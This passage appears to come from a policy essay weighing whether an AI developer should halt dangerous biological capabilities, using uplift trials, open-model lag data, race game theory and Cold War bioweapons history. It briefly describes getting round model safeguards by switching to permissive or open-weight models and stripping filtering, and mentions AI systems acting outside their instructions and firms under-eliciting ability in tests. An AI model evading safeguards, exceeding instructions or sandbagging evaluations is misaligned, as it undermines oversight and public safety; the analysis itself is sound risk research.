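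The models alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so a person who learned when to trust the model could gain more uplift without a new model. One measurement of uplift is not enough, because uplift grows with users' skill as well as with the technology.

Together, the two studies justify a low figure for the danger from beginners in mid-2025, but not applying that figure to the models of late 2026.

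### What the trials leave out

People who already know some biology may be more dangerous with a model than beginners. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training may gain more because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

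The finding that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this decision "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought Sonnet 5, a weaker model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

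Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts. According to the METR piece, such trials would probably be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at inventing something new is difficult to define. Letting skilled teams do dual-use research also requires closer supervision than giving undergraduates routine tasks. The lack of a trial with experts is awkward for a company in Anthropic's position, because the best trial tested the people its models probably help least.

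A small group of experts might still add less to the yearly risk than a much larger group of beginners, since the risk depends on *n* as well as *u*. Nobody knows how many people in either group want to cause a pandemic.

### How long a lead lasts

A company may be only weeks ahead of other large developers that keep their weights private, and months ahead of the developers of open-weight models.

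The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best private ones by four months on average. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag varies a good deal around the average. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi had not quite caught up after five months, but the margins of error on the two scores overlap heavily and the true lag could be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture being assembled.

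Large private developers were much closer to one another. On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 on the index, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6, two weeks later. If any one of these companies had stopped in January, another would probably have offered about the same general ability within a fortnight. Release dates can mislead, though, because a company may have built a model long before releasing it.

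The lag could be longer than four months in biology, because Anthropic has trained its recent models heavily on the subject and a rival with an equally capable general model may not have. It could also be shorter if a developer of open models focused on biology.

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests of abilities relevant to biological risk, but it does not reliably measure one company's lead over another. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next, yet some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. The scores therefore reflect both ability and refusals. That makes them useful for judging the risk from ordinary users, but they can understate what a model could do for a thief or anyone else able to remove the safeguards. To measure a lead in biology, evaluators would need to test every model with its refusals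 switched off, and companies would have to let them.

SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, because real harm requires materials, equipment and physical work as well as a model. If so, the delay is also harder to estimate, because there may be no particular day on which one company has the capability and its rivals do not. For example, a company could be six months ahead of its rivals at designing proteins but level with them at troubleshooting experiments.

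### Why followers catch up

The falling costs that Toner describes explain part of the lag. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the better chips and training methods that lower costs also let the richest developers reach a new level of performance. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else follows as the price falls.

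If the cost of reaching a given ability halves every *h* months, and the leader spends *k* times as much as the follower, the follower catches up after roughly *h* × log₂(*k*) months. Pilz and colleagues cite a company that claimed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a tenth of the price two years later. At that rate, costs halve about every seven months. A rival with a quarter of the leader's budget would catch up after two halvings, or about 14 months, and a rival with the same budget would not lag at all.

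Recent followers seem to have moved faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. If costs halve every seven months, the formula gives a wait of about two years.

Training methods may have improved faster than they used to, and Moonshot may also have learned from what earlier developers had done. The release dates cannot separate these two effects. Better methods from elsewhere would have arrived even if the leader had stopped, but progress that followers owe to the leader belongs in the second term of the sum.

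Anthropic has acted on the second term. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect attempts to use the model for building frontier AI, and an older Opus model answers those requests instead. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Blocking such requests addresses only one way of helping rivals, because they can still learn from a release what is possible.

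A leader's effect on its followers' release dates is probably the most important number that nobody has measured. In the example, two months of hurrying added more than twice as much risk as the company's own model did. A historian can date a rival's release but can't observe when it would have happened without the leader. Staff at the rival may know whether they rushed, and a regulator could ask them.

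### Whether people denied by one model use another

The calculation assumed that the company's own model stops mattering once a rival has an equally good one with weaker safeguards, because attackers would switch to it. There is some evidence that people do switch. The platform in Anthropic's September report sent sensitive questions to more permissive models.

Legitimate scientists also switch models when one limits its help. A researcher in Nigeria who wanted to design a vaccine against Lassa fever tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped substantially more, and the researcher used it to design components for the vaccine. The restrictions did not prevent the work, and someone with worse intentions could also have found that DeepSeek would help more.

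Zhang and colleagues let participants switch freely between models from several companies. They report that 89.6% of the people with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. That figure would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it, so it may overstate how easily people got past them. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, so the result is also a poor guide to how well those protections work.

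The same team suggests that a plausible but wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Wrong answers would reduce switching, but a vaccine researcher whom the company had wrongly flagged could waste months on a false lead, and scientists would have good reason to distrust all the model's other answers.

A user who switches to another model rarely gets equally useful help. The bird flu researcher in the same September report got only limited help from the weaker Claude models. If Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that was unavailable elsewhere, as Anthropic claimed, its safeguards mattered a great deal for as long as that remained true.

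Some people may not switch. Suppose half of the guarded model's 0.2% yearly risk came from people who would use nothing else, perhaps because they already paid for it and knew no alternative. Staying would then add 0.1% for every year after the rival caught up. Over two years it would add 0.2%, enough to make stopping the safer choice even for the company with strong influence.

It seems unlikely that half would stay with one chatbot. Someone willing to spend months on a weapon will probably try a second one, and a well-funded team could run an open-weight model on its own computers. The people least likely to switch are casual beginners, whom models from 2025 helped very little in the laboratory. But this is a guess, because nobody has studied these people, and the proportion who would switch may differ between models.

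### When better safeguards at a rival stop helping

Attackers' ability to switch models also weakens the main argument for staying. In the example, the company with strong influence improved its rival's safeguards for two years. If an open-weight model with the same ability appeared four months after the rival's, attackers could use that instead, and the improvement would stop helping. Cutting the rival's risk by 0.2 points for four months removes only about 0.07%, less than a third of the 0.23% that staying added.

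On these figures, a leader that influences only other private developers should stop. Staying would be justified only if it also influenced the developers of open models. It could persuade some of them by example to leave dangerous data out of training, and it could help to pass laws that bind all of them. Encouraging them to use refusals and classifiers is much less likely to help, because users can remove these.

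A defender of staying could reply that the open model might take longer to arrive in biology, or that many attackers lack the skill to remove its safeguards and run it. Either would lengthen the period in which a private rival's safeguards matter. With a cut of 0.2 points, that period would have to last 14 months for staying to break even.

Nobody has measured how much a leader reduces the risk from its rivals, but part of the effect could be measured. SecureBio describes a test, BioTIER, that checks whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, even disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. Independent evaluators could run it on every major model each year and see whether rivals improve after a leader does. They would still have to work out whether the leader caused the improvement, since a new law or a public scandal might have had the same effect.

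### What a leader could do for defence

The fourth term is zero in the example but may not be in reality. Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can use its better model to build defences before weaker developers catch up, but they warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model is little help.

A leader can also provide the early warning that Toner wants. If Anthropic stopped, governments would have to hope that a rival looked equally hard for dangers and reported what it found. If influence is weak, a warning would have to prevent 0.13% of risk for staying to be worthwhile.

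Four months is long enough for a government to distribute respirators it already owns or issue emergency rules on screening DNA orders, but far too short to develop a universal flu vaccine or refit a country's buildings. In the example, stopping gives governments six months before anyone has the capability, but perhaps without the warning that would make them use the time. A company could try to provide both the time and the warning by stopping and explaining why, although it would then be warning about a model it had not built.

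### Finding out before the lead runs out

Better trials could at least narrow the range for uplift. The METR piece proposes running a large one about twice a year and using the quicker tests that companies already have in between. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But it also took four people's full attention for more than a year, and skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, according to the piece.

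Testing after release makes sense only if the developer can still act on the results. A developer that keeps its weights private can tighten the safeguards if the results are worrying, so it may reasonably accept some extra risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely. Developers of open-weight models can't tighten the safeguards once the weights are published, so they should run the trial before release, even if the delay lets rivals get ahead.

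The Boston trial shows how hard it is for studies to keep up with new models. Four frontier models came out while it was running. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scored higher on Epoch's general index than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models the participants had started with.

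## How competition changes each organisation's best move

If one company stops advancing dangerous biological capabilities, its rivals may slow down because a strong competitor has gone, or speed up to win its customers. The resulting delay could therefore be longer or shorter than the company hoped. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can help work out which response would be in a rival's interest.

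### Two developers and two games

Suppose two developers can each advance a dangerous biological capability or stop. Each developer's score covers everything it cares about, from its sales to the people an attack might kill, and the numbers here are imaginary. A developer that advances alone takes customers worth 5 points from the other. If both advance, neither gains customers. The first model with the capability also creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers each developer's score by 2 points. A second model lowers each score by 1 more point. It adds less risk than the first because an attacker needs only one model.

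Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

| | B stops | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| A advances | 3, −7 | −3, −3 |

A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B stops, A scores 3 by advancing instead of 0, and if B advances, A scores −3 instead of −7. B can reason the same way, so both advance and score −3, although each would have scored 0 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

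Now make the catastrophe three times as bad, so that the first model costs each developer 6 points and the second costs 3 more.

| | B stops | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −11, −1 |
| A advances | −1, −11 | −9, −9 |

A still does better by advancing if B advances, but it now does better by stopping if B stops. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side is willing to stop if it trusts the other to do the same. On these numbers, A should stop if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will stop.

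The tables differ only in the size of the catastrophe. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger from the first model lowers each developer's payoff by less than 5 points, which is what the extra customers are worth. Between 5 and 10 points, they are in an assurance game. Above 10, each does best to stop, whatever the other does.

The two developers may also weigh the danger differently. Suppose A counts it as a loss of 6 points because it cares about everyone an attack might kill, while B counts it as a loss of 2 because it thinks mainly of its own business. B will advance whatever A does. A knows this, so its best reply is to advance too, which gives it −9 instead of −11. A careful company can therefore act like a careless one even though it still considers the danger just as serious.

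### Katja Grace's doubts about the arms race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people too readily treat AI development as an arms race, which is a form of prisoner's dilemma. In her example, building an AI costs 1 point, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. If building also has a 50% chance of destroying everything, at a cost of 10 points to each player, then building alone brings an expected loss of 1 point. Each player then does best by copying the other. By the same arithmetic, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, neither should build even if the other does.

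The threshold for stopping is lower if catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a player whose rival stops should also stop once the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in an assurance game, where each does best to stop if the other stops. A commenter replies that a leader who hopes AI will save him from ageing and death may value winning far more than this ratio implies.

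In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest, in reply to the common objection that AI companies are plainly racing. She compares the companies to cities rushing to drag wooden horses inside their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

These arguments are about AI that could destroy the people who build it, so they apply only partly to biology. An engineered virus might kill many people and leave the developer in business. Grace pointed out in Time that researchers and investors can have different payoffs from everyone else, and this difference is probably larger for biological misuse than for extinction. Companies that think mainly of their own business are therefore more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma over biology. Legal liability could help change that, because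 a company that expects to pay for a catastrophe has to count harm to other people as its own loss.

Grace also built a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. If the careful player puts all its effort into safety, it cannot finish first, but the rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. The careful player still does best by going as slowly as possible.

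Grace admits that her models are flawed and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the advice. Still, the example suggests that a company can let its rivals move ahead and remain useful if they adopt its safety work. In biology, other developers that keep their model weights private could use its methods for screening requests and vetting users. Makers of open-weight models would benefit much less, because their users can remove the screening.

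### When rivals cut corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

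The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to μ and none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ / (*e* × *n*), or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

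| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to each other. Surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know how far along their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is close behind, rather than having to guess, has a reason to cut corners.

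When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Suppose three teams with full enmity have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%. If the leader drops out instead, the new leader is 0.4 ahead and the chance is 60%. But if the third team had a capability of 0.6, the leader's departure would reduce the lead to 0.1 and raise the chance to 90%.

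A careful company in second place therefore makes the world safer by dropping back, at least in this model. A careful leader's best move depends on how close its followers are to one another. Epoch AI's figures are discouraging, because the large private developers were within weeks of each other in general ability in early 2026.

In the race model, all the teams are equally willing to cut corners, and the race ends when one of them finishes. Neither assumption fits biology well. Some developers guard their AI models much better than others, and an attacker could use the second or third AI model that reaches a dangerous capability as easily as the first.

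### A common rule and one lab's restraint

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares labs that race with labs that follow a common limit on capability research. His model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs each use 5% of their computing power for safety and divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Each lab adds to the chance of a catastrophe, defined as losing control of AI, and a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all three. If they avoid catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

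A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger to make up for what the lab would lose. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle, and calculates it as

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is how much value a reward loses with each month of delay. κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs and Gan's values (*r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. When the total risk is small, that is roughly 8 percentage points of risk for each month of delay.

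Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25%. Some lab will win the prize however slowly they all go, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from racing. The industry also counts all of the danger, whereas a racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
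| They race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06%, and 35% at the others | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

When every lab is made to spend five times as much on safety, the labs respond by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%, but the rule would nearly stop capability research and stretch the period from 18 months to 69.

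If one lab holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. Most of this reduction comes from the lab no longer adding to the danger itself. The chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all, so their slowing accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. In biology the reduction would probably be smaller, because attackers can switch to another model.

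If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals can also respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning it, where *N* is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 15 times for five, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are many of them.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts. When he started from 25% instead, the common rule lowered it to 3.8%. He also set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't show that real labs race for this reason. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value for the contest produces that speed, and the risk from biological misuse may well be below 12%.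 Each lab in the model also has to choose one level of research and keep to it, whereas a real company could speed up again when it saw a rival gaining.

One of Gan's findings would be dangerous to apply to biology. In his model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. But publishing methods for improving an AI model's biological skills would also make them available to the people the company was trying to keep them from.

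### What people did when they fell behind

People don't always follow their best strategy, so experiments help show what they actually do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 people who played a race online in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

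The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, but if it had ever played unsafe, it could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds it had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer when the risk was higher, but the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict how they would play either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that if two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just played unsafe. People who had fallen behind also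 tended to play unsafe more often, and people who were ahead less often.

The evidence that players copied their rivals is stronger than the evidence that falling behind changed their choices, despite the paper's title. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings came from searching the data after the original predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer puts other people at risk and may have less reason to be careful.

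The copying is mildly encouraging for a careful company, since rivals who see it hold back may be less inclined to take risks. But after dropping back, the company may be tempted to cut corners to catch up. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A company planning to drop back would be wise to first make its safety rules hard to reverse, while it still feels secure.

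### One mistake among five developers

A dangerous step can happen even if no developer wants to race, because a developer can wrongly believe that the step is safe. Suppose five developers are considering the same dangerous step, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 89%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the developer that most underestimates the danger can decide the outcome for everyone.

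If one of the five developers leaves the field, the chance that someone mistakenly goes ahead falls only from 67% to 59%. The developers could do far better by agreeing to go ahead only if most of them thought the step was safe. At least three would then have to make the same mistake, which would happen about 6% of the time. But if they all relied on the same faulty test, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would be 20% even with a vote. This is one reason independent testing is valuable.

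Requiring all five developers to agree would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could block a harmless step. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly calling such a step dangerous, at least one would block it 67% of the time. Patients would lose out if the step were a better tool for designing drugs. A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, although developers might reasonably ask for more than a bare majority before an irreversible step such as releasing open weights.

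Even if companies don't vote on whether to proceed, each can learn from the others' decisions. If four competent rivals have the same evidence and have all held back, a developer that thinks proceeding is safe should suspect that it has missed something. This inference is harder to make in a competitive industry, where an outsider may not know whether a rival held back out of caution or could not build the model.

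### Promising to stop if rivals do

A company that is afraid to stop alone can promise to stop if certain rivals do the same. If they refuse, it has lost little by offering. Anthropic's policy already contains such a promise for CB-2.

In an assurance game, such a promise may be enough, because no developer gains by breaking its word once each trusts the others to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so the others must be able to detect it. Suppose the scores in the first table are for one year, and A and B agree to stop for two. If B cheats, it gains 3 points a year until A finds out and starts advancing too, and then both lose 3 points a year. B gains overall only if it can hide the cheating for more than a year. In practice, A would have to find out sooner, because A would need time to catch up.

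The company also has to decide which rivals to name in its promise. If it names every developer, a single refusal releases it from the promise, but if it names only two or three large private developers, the others can carry on. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best private ones in 2026, so a pause that left out their makers might soon put the participants behind a model that anyone could download. A sensible promise would specify when the company may start again, and would include the makers of open-weight models if they could be persuaded to join.

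Companies may also worry that an agreement to stop would break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause among the ways labs could cooperate and warns that fear of legal action, even if unfounded, may deter them. He proposes new laws or official guidance to protect responsible cooperation. Gan suggests that regulators could treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices.

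### Checking that a rival has stopped

According to the LessWrong post, verification and assurance are the hard part of any agreement. To verify a halt in biological work, an inspector would need to know what each developer had trained its models on, what those models could do without their safeguards, and who was using them inside the company. Inspecting only the models a company sells would miss any it keeps for itself.

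A halt in all frontier training might be easier to check than a halt in biological training alone, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Training in biology can be tiny by comparison. Maiwald and colleagues largely undid the filtering of their biggest protein model for less than $80. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but it could still go unnoticed among a large company's other computing.

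Models can get better at biology as a by-product of general improvements. An agreement that forbids only deliberate biology training may therefore fail to prevent dangerous capabilities, even if every developer complies. An agreement that forbids the capabilities themselves would require a shared test and an agreed threshold for failing it, but each developer now sets its own thresholds.

A company might not try very hard to bring out its model's full ability in the test. The questions and answers could be too dangerous to publish, so the public would have to trust the inspectors. Laboratory visits might also be inconclusive, because so much of the equipment has both legitimate and harmful uses.

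Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals may race harder when they learn how close they are to each other, yet rivals can't verify an agreement without learning something about each other. An independent inspector could reduce this problem by reporting whether each developer was keeping its promise, but not how capable its models were.

### The proposals of 2026

Two appeals in 2026 sought a coordinated slowdown. In July, AI employees addressed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" to the US government. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei listed bioterrorism among the dangers, but his most immediate worries were the speed of AI progress and AI systems that had acted outside their instructions.

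Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic would first give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary. Agreements with authoritarian governments would come last, and Amodei expected them to be much harder to reach. He was asking for a slower pace that outsiders could verify, not a moratorium, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

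Evaluators with this much access could solve part of the problem in biology. They could examine training data, test models before release and notice whether a team had quietly restarted forbidden work. They would need the expertise to recognise such work and the freedom to report it outside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, a small example of one company matching another's restraint. But a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by abandoning a capability, so his promise doesn't show that OpenAI would also match a halt.

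In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown can suit the leader because everyone keeps their place, so laggards have more reason to refuse, and governments may side with them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

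In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation. A law could bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement, but a company worried about biology need not wait for legislation. It could publicly offer to stop developing a specific capability if certain rivals stopped too, and name those rivals and the evaluators it would trust to check every company, including itself. If the rivals refused, the company would be no further behind than before, and governments would know which developers had refused.

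## What happened when governments and biologists stopped first

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Scientists later held back from three kinds of risky research: combining the DNA of different species, making bird flu spread more easily, and building mirror-image bacteria. They also couldn't be sure that everyone else would join them. How other governments and laboratories responded is some of the best evidence on whether an AI company's restraint would spread.

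### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American biological weapons programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Richard Nixon ended it. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate people, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. The United States destroyed its stockpile and converted its weapons factories, but continued defensive research.

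Nixon gave up less than it might seem by renouncing biological weapons, because he still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and he kept the chemical arsenal. Disease was a poor substitute for either, because it takes days to disable an army and may spread to the attacker's own side. Biological weapons also threatened to give poorer countries a cheap means of mass destruction, and American research was making them easier to develop. The decision had a political benefit too, since many people were angry about the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

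Britain, which no longer had a weapons programme of its own, proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Countries began signing the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. The British draft had included a ban on research and a right to inspect sites, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, as the weapons historian Milton Leitenberg (2014) explains in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

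At the end of 1971, just before signing, Soviet leaders secretly approved a massive expansion of their own offensive programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Several factories could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran part of the programme and tried to engineer germs unknown in nature, according to a summary of Leitenberg's 2012 book from CISSM, the research centre where he works. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

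### Why the Soviet Union carried on

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme in 1928, when no other country had one and long before Nixon gave up America's. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival after the treaty to a small group of senior scientists, military officers and defence-industry officials. They hoped to use the new techniques of molecular genetics to produce germs that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics.

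The Soviets had also learned from the Americans. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of research in the enlarged Soviet programme followed work already visible in the American one before 1969. The US Department of Defense had published technical details of its weapons, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. Rivals that already have a leader's results can therefore benefit from them for years after the leader stops.

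American disinformation may have convinced some Soviet officials that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leaders approved their expansion.

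Leitenberg's accounts of this deception's effects differ in emphasis. The book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas says it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News (2012). After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he concluded in his 2014 testimony that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, because a government that had already decided to cheat might still produce more anthrax if it thought its enemy was doing so. The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

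The defensive research that Nixon kept made suspicion harder to remove. A laboratory testing an anthrax vaccine has to work with anthrax, and without inspections an outsider can't easily tell what else it is doing. Soviet intelligence agencies never located a secret American weapons programme, but they could conclude that the Americans had hidden it well. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed in the American programme until he toured several of its supposed sites in December 1991.

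It is hard to know how many of his colleagues sincerely shared this belief. Since 1949, Soviet officials had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons, and Leitenberg says they made up every accusation. Officials who wanted the programme to continue also had an interest in believing that the enemy had one.

### What the United States lost and gained

The United States seems to have lost little military security. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents for use as weapons, but its stockpiles still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. Soviet delivery systems couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. American allies therefore bore more of the risk than Americans did.

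Nixon may have lost some bargaining power by ending the offensive programme first, because he could no longer offer to end it in return for inspections. A promise to end it only if the Soviet Union accepted inspections might have done better, though the Soviet Union would probably have refused. Even after Russia had admitted to the Soviet programme and, in September 1992, agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories, it dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. In 2014 three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

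In return, the United States gained a treaty against a weapon it didn't need, and it could credibly ask others to obey that treaty. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the secret Soviet programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close it. They would have been much less convincing if the United States had still been making the same weapons.

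The pressure achieved little for years. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish it but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. A single AI company that gives up a capability will have far less power over its rivals than Washington had over a government that needed American help.

Nobody can know what the Soviet Union would have done if Nixon had continued the American biological weapons programme. It might have built a larger programme of its own, because it would have had more American research to copy and a real threat to cite as justification. The evidence shows that a determined rival could ignore American restraint and hide the fact for nearly two decades, but it does not show that this restraint caused the Soviet expansion.

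### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success persuading one another. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as those that might accidentally create bacteria that made new toxins or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. Scientists could continue with safer uses of the technique.

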